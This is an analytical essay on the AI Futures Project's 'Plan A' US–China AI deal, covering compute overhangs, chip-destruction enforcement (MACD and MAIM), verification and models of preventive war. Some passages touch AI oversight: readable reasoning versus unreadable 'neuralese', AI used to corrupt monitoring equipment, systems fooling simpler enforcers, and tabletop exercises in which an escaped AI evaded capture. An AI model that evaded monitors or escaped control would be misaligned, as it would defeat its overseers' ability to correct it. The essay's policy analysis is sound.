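Davidson's arithmetic is right, but he has rounded the speed-up factor down. In the AI Futures Project's *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* (2026), published the day after the scenario, the best guess is that ten times *less* research compute makes an intelligence explosion six times slower, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8. If the same factor applies to increases, the range of results is very wide:

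| Speed-up for each tenfold rise in compute | A one-year explosion in 2033 | A one-year explosion in 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 30 days | 2.4 days |
| 5 (Davidson's figure) | 15 days | 14 hours |
| 6 (AI Futures Project's best guess) | 10 days | 7 hours |
| 8 | 6 days | 2 hours |

The factor probably doesn't apply equally to increases, because some work takes time no matter how many chips are available. A commenter on *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* gives the example of a task that returns results a week after each attempt. More chips allow more attempts at once, but researchers still have to wait a week to learn from any of them. Compressing a year into a day would require finding a way around nearly every such delay immediately.

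Even a small share of waiting that compute can't shorten would make the explosion much slower. Suppose waiting makes up 10% of a year-long explosion, and the rest speeds up as Davidson says. The explosion would then take about 50 days in 2033 and 37 days in 2040, making it seven to ten times faster instead of 25 to 600 times. That would still be very fast for governments that need weeks to reach agreement, but it would leave time to notice what was happening.

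Plan A's growth in compute is also much faster than recent growth. *Compute Forecast*, from the same team's earlier AI 2027 scenario, projected growth of 2.25 times a year between March 2025 and December 2027. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that OpenAI's stock of compute grows about 2.2 times a year, and projects that each further tenfold increase will add about a year to the time that expansion takes. At 2.25 times a year, the world would have only 11 times as much compute after three years. By Davidson's formula, the explosion would then be about five and a half times faster, so one that would have taken a year would take about two months.

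The estimate for 2040 is less sensitive to this, because Plan A slows its growth after 2033. Ten years of growth at a steady 2.25 times a year would still multiply the stock by about 3,300 and make the explosion nearly 300 times faster, without allowing for waiting or longer lead times. A reader questioned whether power, memory chips and factories could keep up with the scenario. Its authors replied that these shortages do slow growth, but not enough to prevent the assumed rates.

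The growth rates are therefore assumptions in a scenario, and the year-long explosion is an example. The factor of five comes from a model of something that has never happened, and most of the AI Futures Project's uncertainty about it comes from not knowing how fast software is improving now. But supporters of limiting compute can't simply dismiss the factor, because their case relies on it too. If AI research needs so much compute that taking chips away slows it sharply, then adding chips should speed it up, at least until unavoidable delays become the main limit. If chips hardly matter, the overhang is harmless, but a cap on compute also achieves little.

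The damage from the overhang also depends on how dangerous the first race would have been. Davidson notes that if an unrestrained explosion were already 99% likely to kill everyone, making it 100 times faster could hardly make matters worse. But if a chip shortage would have prevented any explosion, Plan A might cause one.

### More chips or better software

Plan A lets compute grow, arguing that this is the safer way to make AI more capable. With enough chips, developers can run very large models that reason step by step in ordinary language, which people can read and check for signs of trouble. Better algorithms might get the same ability from smaller models that reason in "neuralese", internal numerical signals that people can't read. Davidson agrees that growth through compute is probably safer and considers this a big advantage.

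The AI Futures Project ties this preference to a deal that can be reversed through mutual chip destruction. It also thinks some algorithmic progress is unavoidable, because solving the alignment problem will probably produce some as a side effect.

Davidson's alternative is to stop building chips and chip factories first, and then let software improve slowly. If this deal collapsed, the race would resume with roughly the hardware that existed when the deal began. The first AI systems that people could safely use would be less capable, and researchers would need help from these systems to learn how to align neuralese models. He argues that researchers will have to learn this eventually under either plan.

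The main drawback is that algorithms leak to hidden projects. Davidson suggests improving security and favoring algorithms that work only on a very large scale. Legitimate projects could also design their chips and software together, so that the software ran badly on anyone else's hardware. It isn't clear how well this would work, since a determined thief could adapt the software, especially with help from AI.

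He leans towards freezing hardware first, mainly because it keeps more options open. If software progress proved too dangerous, members could switch to building more data centres, though this would take a while. If they instead let hardware grow first and then couldn't police it, they would have to destroy data centres and factories worth enormous sums, and the owners would resist.

This is a good argument about politics, but software progress is physically harder to reverse than hardware progress, because governments can destroy chips but nobody can make the world forget an algorithm. A software-first plan would use up safety margin that no later agreement could restore. Davidson's preference therefore depends on his doubt that governments would ever destroy the chips, and someone who trusted them to do it would have less reason to share his preference.

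The AI Futures Project, which wrote Plan A, treats the criticism as an open question. In its list of further work, it asks for a version of the scenario that limits capabilities mainly through compute, which it says might be easier to enforce. It also asks how much a ban on large experiments would slow software progress. If the effect is small, Plan A as written wouldn't hold software back, and members might have to limit overall compute anyway.

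Some readers would go further and remove the overhang. One proposes that the United States, its allies and China destroy many of their AI chips, the factories that make them and the most advanced chipmaking machines, and disperse the teams that know how to build them. This reader guesses that rebuilding would take 10 to 20 years even if everyone tried, which would leave time to revive the agreement. Plan A replies that this might be as good as its own proposal or better, except that hidden chips would pose a greater danger, as described earlier.

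China's attempt to build its own advanced lithography machines gives some idea of how long rebuilding might take. Another participant in the discussion cites press reports that a Chinese team including former ASML engineers completed a prototype in 2025 and aims to make working chips by 2028. The participant dates the effort to roughly 2019, so it will have taken about nine years if it succeeds on time. The team had experienced people and could buy parts from a working supply chain. Such people and parts would be scarcer after a deliberate dismantling, though the designs would survive unless somebody destroyed them too.

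Another commenter warns that if chips keep getting cheaper and more efficient during a long pause, the race that follows could be much faster than the one the pause prevented. A freeze that stopped chip factories but let chip research continue would therefore be only a partial safeguard.

### Whom a collapse would favour

A collapse would also change who is ahead. Davidson gives Plan A's projected shares of the world's compute in 2040, along with shares of the reserve chips countries keep in storage. The reserves match what each country held before the deal.

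| | United States | China | Rest of the world | US compute for each unit of Chinese compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve stocks | 80% | 8% | 12% | 10 |
| Data centres in use in 2040 | 35% | 20% | 45% | 1.75 |

If the race resumed with all the data centres intact, the American advantage in chips would have fallen from tenfold to less than twofold. China would also have caught up in algorithms, because companies would have had to publish them. Davidson thinks China could then plausibly win, since it can build factories and machines faster than the United States. If the two sides destroyed each other's data centres under MACD, the tenfold American advantage would return, but China would keep what it had learned about algorithms and probably about making chips. If the reserves are the same size as the pre-deal stocks, most of the hardware overhang would also be gone.

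Davidson thinks a Chinese victory would be dire because it would probably lead to a single global dictator. Still, he judges that Plan A reduces the risk of an AI takeover much more than it raises the chance of Chinese dominance. An American victory in the original race would not necessarily disperse power either. Alexander says in *Introducing Plan A* that an intelligence explosion without the plan would either end the world or leave it under "permanent techno-oligarchy".

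The narrower gap is also a large part of the deal's appeal to Beijing. Davidson would like variants of the plan that keep the present balance, but the better a deal preserves the American lead, the less reason China has to sign it. Narrowing the gap could also harm both countries. In the racing model, a leader whose capabilities are public takes precautions in proportion to its lead, so if the deal failed after bringing the two countries level, the eventual winner would have less room for safety.

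It is less certain how much of its lead the United States would lose because of the deal, since it might lose some anyway. Rodriguez and Cox report that Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project now thinks Washington should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He reasons that Chinese progress largely follows American progress, so slowing American progress would also slow China's. If he is right, China already gets many of the algorithms that Plan A would publish, and the larger change would be in chips.

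### What happened after other pauses

Well before Plan A, people argued that pauses create overhangs. In the usual version, laboratories are forbidden to train larger models, but chips keep improving and academics keep writing papers, so developers skip several steps at once when the pause ends. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement adds that researchers would keep some results private in anticipation of the pause ending, and that existing models would gain better tools during the pause. On this view, safety measures built during the pause would have to withstand a sudden surge as well as the progress that would have happened anyway.

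Nuclear testing offers the closest parallel. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in late 1958, but their laboratories kept designing bombs. The Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September 1961 and within two months exploded the most powerful bomb ever tested. In 1962 the world's nuclear powers carried out almost 180 tests, more than in any other year. The surge looks like an overhang, but it mostly made up for lost time, since tests averaged only about 60 a year from 1959 to 1962, close to the rate in 1957. It came so quickly that neither side had long to reconsider, yet in 1963 the same three countries agreed to ban all tests except those underground.

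Battleships show a weaker effect. Japan laid down the *Yamato* in November 1937, less than a year after the naval treaty expired, and built it to nearly twice the treaty's limit of 35,000 tons. Its 18-inch guns were the largest ever mounted on a battleship, but both Japan and Britain had already designed ships with guns of that size before the treaty stopped them in 1922. The pause therefore seems to have delayed such guns by about 15 years without leading to larger ones.

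Capability sometimes declines during a pause. The United States last landed people on the Moon in 1972. When it decided to go back, it had to develop a new rocket because the factories and many of the skills needed to build the old one were gone.

Three examples can't settle what would happen after a pause in AI, and none of them involved a technology that could speed up its own development. They do count against the claim that every pause produces a dangerous surge. During the nuclear moratorium the laboratories stayed open and the bomb designers kept working, so both sides had something ready to test, whereas the Moon programme lost its production lines. Plan A would resemble the nuclear moratorium, but with far more growth during the pause. A freeze on chip factories would be closer to the Moon programme, especially if it lasted long enough for the engineers to retire.

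## Destroying data centres to enforce the deal

If a growing stock of chips makes a failed deal dangerous, the members could arrange to destroy the chips when the deal fails. Plan A does this through Mutually Assured Compute Destruction (MACD), which lets the United States and China each destroy the data centres the other has built since the deal began. Under the similarly named Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), states threaten to sabotage a rival's AI project without any agreement. Both depend on whether a government would carry out the threat.

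### Sabotage without a treaty

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) in March 2025. According to Longterm Wiki's summary, rival states keep each other from dominating AI by credibly threatening to sabotage any project that would upset the balance. Each government knows that a dash for superintelligence would frighten the others, so it avoids anything that looks like one. Hendrycks and his co-authors think this arrangement could be stable if states maintain it. They want governments to tell each other in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals see some of what happens inside.

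The threat works only on states. *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, a post defending the proposal, says that powerful nations can deter each other but can't reliably deter non-state groups, so the strategy also includes keeping advanced chips away from those groups. The post concedes that a superintelligence would probably have to undermine nuclear deterrence before its owner could dominate the world, and that this would be hard to do. A government that trusts its nuclear weapons to protect it whatever happens in AI has much less reason to attack anyone's data centres.

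Some people may already be recommending attacks. The OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), an entry in its incident monitor, describes a report by the Washington think tank CNAS that suggested strikes to stop China from reaching AGI first. The entry is AI-generated, so it is poor evidence of what the report recommends, and the real proposal may be milder.

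According to Longterm Wiki, critics of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) at MIRI, RAND and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy doubt that states could observe each other's AI projects well enough, and find the red lines unclear. They also worry about escalation and think AI differs too much from nuclear weapons for the analogy to hold. MIRI argues that MAIM's stability depends on AI projects staying visible and vulnerable. A state can't threaten a project it doesn't know about or can't reach, and MAIM gives every state a reason to hide and harden its own projects.

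Supporters answer that MAIM describes the strategic situation that already exists, and that states could use it as a basis for cooperation and verification. If the situation is already as they describe, states would face threats of sabotage even without a regime, so a treaty wouldn't be solely responsible for them. But describing the situation doesn't make the threats credible. The claim about cooperation seems more promising, since a government that opens its data centres to reassure a nervous rival has already accepted some of what a treaty would require.

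One attempt to model attacks on compute suggests that even extensive attacks would delay a determined state by only roughly one to five years, and by no more than three if they came in the last year before superintelligence. The state can seize the surviving chips and give them to its leading project, which in one modelled case nearly cancels the damage. The delay could be longer than the model suggests, because it assumes that the state keeps building on its original schedule, and investors might well refuse to fund new data centres that could be bombed. The model also leaves out how the attack would change the state's attitude to its attacker. A country that has just lost its data centres to a rival will probably race harder and listen less to warnings, so a year gained this way is worth less than a year of agreed restraint.

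### Sabotage by agreement

Under MACD, each member deliberately makes itself vulnerable. Daniel Kokotajlo describes how in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview recorded in July 2026. New chips would stop working if the rival country stopped sending them a code. New American data centres would be built in Mongolia, next to China, and new Chinese ones in Canada. If the deal broke down, China could seize the sites in Mongolia. Kokotajlo presumes that the staff would destroy the chips before letting an enemy have them, so nobody would need to fire missiles at the outskirts of Washington to eliminate them.

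He recommends using both methods. Some people he has spoken to think no president would put American data centres in Mongolia, while others think politicians would never trust a technical switch that somebody might hack. The choice of countries is flexible, and he expects several to volunteer in return for money, part-ownership or the influence they would gain from hosting the world's AI.

| | MAIM | MACD |
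|---|---|---|
| Basis | No agreement, so each state uses its own judgement | A term of the US–China deal |
| Trigger | A rival's bid for AI dominance | A dangerous violation, or a breakdown of the deal for any other reason |
| Why the threat is feasible | Data centres are large and hard to protect | Members deliberately put new ones within each other's reach |
| Source of warning | Intelligence work and whatever the rival discloses | Monitoring and published research logs |
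| Likely price of acting | Retaliation in some form | Loss of one's own new data centres |

Under MACD, Kokotajlo would want the new data centres destroyed if a member stopped being transparent, or even if the two countries fought over something else, such as Taiwan.

### Noticing a violation

Davidson objects that if a member started an intelligence explosion in its monitored data centres, detection could take days, by which time the explosion might be over. Even if it were only half finished, the defector could copy out the model weights and its new algorithms before losing the chips, and would then have a large lead in the race to rebuild. A defector might also corrupt the monitoring equipment, perhaps by using millions of expert-level AIs to look for weaknesses in it. Davidson suggests that AI systems everywhere should refuse to help with this, but he admits that the people strengthening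 the equipment have to study the same weaknesses.

Kokotajlo's answer, in the 80,000 Hours interview, is Plan A's research transparency. A laboratory could misbehave for a month between an auditor's monthly visits, but rivals reading its published logs could raise the alarm at once. This addresses slow inspections well, but it does less about corrupted equipment, because forged logs would mislead the rivals just as they would mislead an auditor.

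People may still disagree about whether a project is dangerous even when the logs are accurate. In Plan A's scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on continual learning, which would let an AI system pick up new abilities while in use. Chinese regulators think the work is fine, but American regulators are alarmed because their safety checks rely on a system not changing after it has been tested. The dispute reaches the two presidents, who bargain and threaten until Xi agrees to a ban in both countries.

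*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical essay, objects that this is not a procedure. Trade agreements have rules for settling disputes so that members don't have to resort to raw power, but Plan A sets out no definite steps between a dispute and destroying both countries' most valuable investments. In a reply to the essay, Kokotajlo says that his team debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better design, but that transparency plus MACD is already better than having neither. In the interview, he adds that governments would have their usual tools, such as tariffs. The essay suggests that the gap may exist because any voting rule that suited Washington would tend not to suit Beijing.

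### Deciding whether to act

Davidson is most concerned about the decision to destroy. If the United States defects, China can destroy the American data centres and lose its own, or keep its own and race. Destroying the American data centres would certainly do China enormous harm, and it wouldn't help China win, because the reserve chips described earlier would survive and restore the American advantage in compute. China would therefore destroy the American data centres only if it was convinced that a fast intelligence explosion was likely to end in disaster for everyone.

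The choice can be written as an inequality. Let $p_r$ be the chance of catastrophe if the race goes on and $p_d$ the chance if the state destroys the compute. Let $L$ be the loss from a catastrophe and $C$ the cost of destroying the compute, including the state's own. It should act only if

$$(p_r - p_d)\,L > C$$

If $L = 100$ and $C = 20$, cutting the risk from 60% to 30% is worth 30, which is more than the cost. Cutting it from 40% to 30% is worth only 10, so the state would not destroy the data centres. The next table shows how high the risk from racing must be before destruction is worthwhile, again with $L = 100$.

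| Risk remaining after destruction | Cost of 10 | Cost of 20 | Cost of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 20% | 40% |
| 30% | 40% | 50% | 70% |
| 50% | 60% | 70% | 90% |

The risk that would remain after an attack matters as much as the harm the attack would do. That risk will be high if the defector has already copied its weights to a safe place, and it will rise with each day of delay. Suppose the race carries a 60% risk, and prompt action would cut that to 30%, but waiting a few days for better evidence means cutting it only to 45%. The delay halves the reduction in risk from 30 percentage points to 15. If the harm of attacking outweighs the smaller reduction but not the larger one, a leader would be right to destroy the data centres promptly but not after the delay.

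Kokotajlo agrees that the losses would be huge, and he wants them to be. If they were small, governments would be constantly tempted to destroy compute. They might do it in a quarrel over tariffs, and each power could veto any AI development it disliked. When the losses are huge, they would do it only to prevent something worse. Members could make the threat more graduated, for instance by letting a state withhold codes from a tenth of its rival's chips. That threat would be more credible as a response to a moderate violation, but also easier to abuse, which Kokotajlo's blunt version is meant to prevent.

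In the 80,000 Hours interview, Luisa Rodriguez asks Kokotajlo what happens if both countries back down. He imagines a president who favours AI and some progress in safety research. American companies say they can now build superintelligence safely, but the rest of the world isn't sure. The other countries may be too afraid of the economic damage to act, and the United States goes ahead. Kokotajlo still considers this a massive improvement on today's path, partly because the world would have had several more years to prepare and partly because the other countries would have acted if the danger had seemed great enough.

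The second reason is weaker than it sounds, because the other powers might not act even if the risk of catastrophe were high. If destruction costs 20 and would leave a 30% risk, a rational leader tolerates any risk up to 50%. Inaction would be more reassuring if leaders thought catastrophe was vastly worse than economic ruin. With $L = 1{,}000$ and the same cost, a risk reduction of two percentage points is enough to justify destruction. MACD's credibility therefore depends largely on whether leaders believe that loss of control could mean extinction, and Davidson notes that presidents change and public support for a pause may fade.

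Destroying data centres would also do more economic damage as the deal went on, so governments would become less likely to do it even as the growing stock of chips made enforcement more necessary. In the scenario, only 8% of Americans still have jobs by 2036–37, and the rest live on a citizens' dividend. *Introducing Plan A* reports that the government pegs this dividend to compute, and that it grows from $25,000 a person in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, after allowing for falling prices. A president who gave up the country's data centres that year would also be giving up most voters' income.

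Deterrence can work even when a response isn't certain, though. If a government considering defection expects to gain 10 when nobody responds and to lose 20 when somebody does, it will comply as long as it puts the chance of a response above one in three. If it expects to gain 60, because it believes it can control a superintelligence and win, it will comply only if it puts that chance above three in four. MACD would probably deter a cautious government, but the main concern for the regime is a government that thinks the danger is exaggerated.

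### How the nuclear comparison misleads

The name MACD echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which neither nuclear power attacks because the other would strike back. MACD instead uses the threat of an attack to deter a forbidden AI project. Davidson points out that mutual vulnerability then discourages enforcement. If China knows it will lose its own data centres by destroying American ones, it has a reason not to enforce the deal.

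A country that catches a rival racing also has more to lose by striking its data centres than a country under nuclear attack has by retaliating. The country under attack is about to lose its cities whatever it does, while the other still has a working economy and can keep it for now by doing nothing.

The warning signs differ too. Radar can show that missiles are on the way, and each side knows that the other can see them. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* asks readers to imagine that the warning came instead from a panel of experts notorious for disagreeing. Leaders on both sides would then suspect that somebody might use MACD for reasons unrelated to AI safety. If China depended less on AI chips than the United States did, it might destroy everyone's chips to gain an economic advantage, and an unstable American president might do it on impulse. Each government would have to consider these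 possibilities before signing, when the danger from AI is still vague and uncertain but the power that government would be handing its main rival is quite definite.

MACD might be easier to carry out because Kokotajlo designed it to be nearly bloodless, so a leader could order it without killing anyone directly. The economic cost would still be a reason to hesitate.

### Letting machines decide

Davidson suggests that, as the stock of chips grows, members could program highly reliable AI systems to bomb the data centres as soon as they detect a violation, without a human decision. This would solve the credibility problem because no leader could hesitate or give in to lobbyists, and a would-be defector could no longer count on the other side backing down.

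A false alarm would also be catastrophic for the economy. Suppose the system assesses the evidence once a day and wrongly detects a violation on one day in 10,000. Over ten years, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 31%. To get it below 1%, the system could make an error on no more than about one day in 360,000, and nobody could test it under realistic conditions for anywhere near that long. An outsider who wanted to ruin both economies might also try to fake a violation. And if experts can't agree on whether continual learning is dangerous, the system would have to apply a cruder rule, such as a limit on the compute used in one experiment. It could enforce that rule reliably, but a defector would look for a dangerous method that stayed within the limit.

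Davidson's fix would need trustworthy AI systems before the regime had found out how to make them. According to *Introducing Plan A*, fully aligned AIs get the final say over nuclear weapons around 2040, when everyone is very certain of them. Until then, the plan keeps its most capable systems in guarded data centres because nobody is sure what they want, and those are the years when the fix would be needed. The enforcing system could be much simpler than the systems it polices, which would make it easier to check but also easier for those systems to fool.

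Automatic bombing would also conflict with the understanding Bessent reported after the Shenzhen meeting, that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. The codes for the chips offer a milder form of automation. If an official had to approve each renewal, the chips would shut down by default when a government couldn't decide. Nobody would have to order an attack, and if the chips survived, the other side could switch them back on after a false alarm. But the same default would stop both economies in any serious quarrel, or if the communications link failed.

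### Carrying it out

Even if a government decides at once to attack, the attack could fail. Davidson worries that a country planning to defect would first disable the shutdown mechanism and prepare to defend its data centres with troops. He suggests barring each country from having any military presence near its own data centres or the countries that host them. Placing sites in Mongolia and Canada would help, since the United States would find it difficult to defend a site on China's border. A defector would have to defeat both the codes and the foreign siting, so each provides a backup if the other fails.

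A third frontier power would complicate this. If Europe caught up, its data centres would have to be within reach of both the United States and China. Davidson expects some would end up near the United States and others near China, so the United States could no longer stop a European project alone and would have to trust China to help. China and Europe could also race together, and the United States couldn't prevent it. Kokotajlo expects long negotiations over who gets the power to destroy what, and finds it very plausible that they would fail.

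The members would also have to target chip factories, because surviving factories would soon replace the lost chips. If the world's stock of chips has been growing at a constant rate and the factories keep to their schedule, they make as many chips in one doubling time as existed at its start. Even if every chip were destroyed, the factories would therefore rebuild the stock in one doubling time. That is about ten months if compute grows 2.25 times a year, and about five months at the fivefold annual growth Plan A assumes for the early 2030s.

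So Davidson says the members would have to destroy the factories too, and the robots that could quickly build new ones. Plan A confines both to special economic zones that the other side can easily destroy. By the late 2030s, carrying out MACD in full would mean destroying most of the physical economy. Davidson thinks governments probably wouldn't do it, and cites Nvidia's successful lobbying against export controls as a small example of the pressure they would face. Lobbying doesn't always succeed, and Washington tightened its chip restrictions again in November 2026. But those restrictions cost American companies some sales in China, whereas MACD would put many of them out of business.

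### After the chips are gone

Suppose destroying the data centres works anyway, at the start of 2035. At the growth rates in Plan A's supplement, the world would have had about 1,000 times as much compute by then as in 2030. The destruction would leave the world with only the reserve chips, and Kokotajlo hopes this would more or less restore the situation before the deal.

The hardware would be roughly the same, but the algorithms would be better. If they had improved 1.5-fold a year, the reserve chips would do the work of about 7.6 times as many chips in 2030. That is a small overhang compared with the one destroyed, which would have combined the same algorithms with 1,000 times the hardware. Destroying the data centres would therefore remove most of the danger of an extremely fast race.

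The models would be harder to destroy than the data centres. The mid-2030s systems in Plan A match top human experts, and anyone who saved the weights could run some copies on reserve chips. A company racing after a collapse in 2035 would already have expert-level AI researchers, which it would have had to build first in a 2030 race. But five years of published safety research would also survive. The new race would be safer than one in 2030 if safety methods had improved more than the AI systems doing the research.

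Hidden chips would also matter more. The secret project in Plan A's scenario would have a negligible share of the world's compute in 2035, but its share would return to about 0.25% once everyone else had only their reserves left. That would still be small, unless other governments kept their reserves in storage out of caution.

Ordinary people would be much poorer. Most would have been out of work for years, living on a dividend from data centres that had now been destroyed, along with the factories and robots that had made nearly everything. Their governments would be under great pressure to rebuild quickly, even if nobody wanted superintelligence. The first large data centres to reopen could be used to restore the food supply or to restart the race to superintelligence, and rivals who had just destroyed each other's economies would have trouble believing that the data centres were for food.

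Kokotajlo's team has run about 100 tabletop exercises on AI crises, in which people play governments, companies and AIs. In three or four, he told 80,000 Hours, an AI escaped and the frightened governments shut down most of the world's data centres. An international body then began planning a slow rebuild while the United States, China or both ran small secret projects, and the escaped AI moved between scattered computers to avoid capture. The exercises ran out of time before anyone could see who won.

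## War as cause and consequence of collapse

War could cause a cooperative regime to collapse or result from its collapse. The members might fight over something unrelated to AI and stop cooperating. One member might bomb another's data centres to enforce the agreement, and the fighting might spread. Or a state might attack because it expects a rival's lead in AI to become irreversible. The collapse of a regime makes such an attack more likely. This route to war is also the hardest to understand, because both sides would usually do better by striking a deal.

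### Taiwan, and strikes that spread

Taiwan is the most obvious place for the United States and China to fight over something other than AI. China claims the island, and the United States arms it and might defend it. A war there would probably end an AI regime within days, since neither side would let the other's inspectors into its data centres. Both would also want their best AI for choosing targets and breaking into enemy networks, even if that meant exceeding the ceiling they had agreed on. Under Plan A, the war could also trigger MACD.

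AI facilities could become targets even in a war fought over something else. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, is mostly about wars that AI might cause. But one contributor, the strategist Karl Mueller, notes that in a war over Taiwan, the United States or China might attack the other's AI sector to coerce it or to weaken its economy and armed forces.

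Enforcement could lead to war more directly. Another contributor, Miles Brundage, distinguishes a coalition that threatens force over a clear breach of agreed standards from a state that strikes first because no standards exist. He wants a range of possible responses, each with a specified trigger. This would help before a crisis, because a government would know what would bring an attack, but it would help less after a missile strike. A large data centre might also run military logistics or cyber defence, so its owner couldn't be sure that the strike was only about the treaty. If the owner retaliated against the base that launched the missiles, the two countries would be fighting an ordinary war.

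### Why a state might fight now

James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) argues that because war is costly, there should always be some division of the disputed thing that both sides prefer to fighting. It gives two main reasons why rational governments might still fight. They may hide or exaggerate their strength and so misjudge each other. Or, even if they agree about their strength, they may be unable to promise credibly that they will keep a bargain later, which Fearon calls a commitment problem.

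Suppose two states dispute something worth 10 a year, or 100 in total at the discount factor of 0.9 used earlier. The winner of a war keeps all of it, and each side loses 10 by fighting. The rising state has a 40% chance of winning a war this year, but its AI project will raise that chance to 80% from next year on.

If the declining state fights now, it can expect 60% of 100 minus the cost of 10, so 50. A war next year would be worth only 20 − 10 = 10 to it. The rising state will know this and will offer it no more than 10 from then on. Even if the rising state gives up the whole prize for this year, waiting is worth only

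$$10 + 0.9 \times 10 = 19$$

The declining state therefore attacks. Both states would have preferred a permanent split of 55% for the declining state and 45% for the rising state, because they can expect only 50% and 30% from a war now. But next year the rising state would be strong enough to demand more, and no court could hold it to the bargain.

In Fearon's model, the declining state prefers war when

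$$\delta p_2 - p_1 > c(1-\delta)^2$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the rising state's chances of winning this year and next year, and $c$ is the declining state's losses from fighting, measured in years' worth of the prize. In the example $c = 1$, so a jump from 40% to 46% is enough to cause a war, but a jump to 45% isn't. A state that climbed from 40% to 80% by four points a year would never provoke an attack, because each year its rival would gain more from another year of peace than it lost by waiting. Powell (2006) argues that the same mechanism, a large and rapid shift in power, underlies several kinds of war that Fearon treats separately.

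The collapse of a regime could cause a war by speeding up a shift in power. Fearon notes that a rising state can avoid an attack by giving up or limiting the sources of its new strength. Verified limits on AI do this for both sides at once. If the limits fail after chips and unused algorithms have piled up, a shift in power that might have taken ten years could take one.

A declining state does better to wait if war would be destructive enough. In the example, waiting is better once the war's damage to the declining state exceeds 50. If nuclear weapons raise that damage to 100, fighting now is worth −40 and waiting is worth 10, so the state accepts its decline.

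The declining state might still attack if it thought the peace would be unbearable. Suppose it values domination by the rival at −200, whether that comes from a lost war or from the rival's AI. Waiting is then worth 10 − 180 = −170. Fighting now, with nuclear damage valued at −100, is worth 60 − 80 − 100 = −120. The state would choose nuclear war, but only if it were fairly confident that the AI project would succeed. If failure would leave the two states sharing the prize equally, it should attack only if it puts the chance of success above about 78%.

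*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on LessWrong, applies Fearon's account to superintelligence and finds a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state develops it, mostly because of the commitment problem. The historical evidence for this kind of war is more limited. Fearon thinks German leaders' fear of growing Russian power made them much more willing to risk war in 1914, but he doubts that this fear alone would have caused one.

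Taiwan also fits another commitment problem in Fearon's paper. Some territory is a source of power, so giving it up makes the next demand harder to refuse. Finland refused to cede a few small islands to Stalin in 1939 partly because it expected him to use them to press for more. Taiwan's factories make most of the world's advanced AI chips, so a country that controlled them intact would have far more leverage in later disputes about AI.

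### Whether an AI race makes war likelier

The RAND and Perry World House collection includes differing views on this. Sarah Kreps argues that the greatest danger comes before AGI arrives, while governments can't tell how far their rivals have got. She compares this period with 1945 to 1962, when American and Soviet uncertainty contributed to repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. In her view, faster development would shorten the period before AGI and leave less time for miscalculation. Once AGI existed, it could also simulate how a blockade or sanctions would play out, and rivals whose forecasts agreed would be less likely to misread each other.

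Kreps's argument depends on other governments being able to follow progress through evidence such as published test results and the scale of computing. She concedes that a state which opened up while its rival stayed secret might be worse off. Fearon's model suggests that a shift in power is dangerous when it is fast, visible and well understood. Transparency would therefore reduce the wars that come from misjudgement, but it could make a preventive war more likely by showing the declining state how little time it had left. A regime with inspections would provide much of the transparency Kreps wants without the rapid shift in power.

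Brundage thinks speed is the problem. He points out that the Cold War became fairly stable only after years of diplomacy and strategic thinking, whereas the balance in AI could change within weeks or months. A government that believed a rival was about to neutralise its nuclear weapons might feel it had to strike on incomplete information. He also warns of a flash war, in which automated systems on both sides react to each other so quickly that the fighting escalates beyond human control before anyone understands it.

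Fearon, who also contributed to the collection, thinks the main fear is exaggerated because getting AGI first would bring a much smaller military advantage than many strategists assume, and would not justify a preventive attack. To escape nuclear retaliation, a state would have to destroy its rival's submarines, mobile launchers and hidden warheads all at once, or stop every weapon that survived. It could never test such an operation realistically, and the rival could add decoys, isolate its command systems from outside networks or smuggle bombs into the attacker's cities. North Korea is tiny beside the United States, but the difficulty of escaping nuclear retaliation makes it quite secure against invasion.

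Fearon argues that war between nuclear powers will remain extremely destructive and that AI won't make losing to a rival nearly as bad as the −200 in the numerical example. His argument is convincing about conquest but less reassuring about loss of control, on which he says he has no considered view. He accepts that AI might help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan, though he expects it to favour defenders in most conventional fighting.

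Mueller points out that leaders who believe a rival is about to win a decisive strategic advantage may attack even if no such advantage exists. But he also gives reasons why they might not. For example, China might be content to let American companies go first and then copy them, in which case bombing those companies' data centres would be self-defeating.

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper by Burdette and Demelash that Mueller cites, sets out the conditions that make such an attack more or less likely. According to the newsletter Import AI, the paper concludes that the race does raise the risk of war if people believe in powerful AI. This is awkward for government advisers, because a leader has to take AI very seriously to accept a strict treaty, but the same leader has more reason to attack if there is no treaty or if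 the treaty fails. Warnings about superintelligence may therefore be safest when they come with a workable agreement.

Other RAND researchers doubt that an attack would succeed. According to *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends making the American AI industry more resilient instead of trying to win the race or slow it. Resilience would help against a first strike, but it would also make a treaty harder to enforce, because a data centre that can survive an enemy attack can also survive an enforcement strike. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race as a series of games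 and finds that shared existential risks could create conditions for cooperation.

### The Iran nuclear deal

Iran's nuclear deal is a recent agreement whose collapse was followed by war. In July 2015, Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China to limit uranium enrichment in return for sanctions relief. It could enrich to no more than 3.67%, compared with the roughly 90% needed for a bomb. It also had to cut its centrifuges by about two-thirds, stop enriching at the underground plant at Fordow, and accept close monitoring by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). If Iran cheated, any of the other main parties could bring back UN sanctions without risking a veto in the Security Council.

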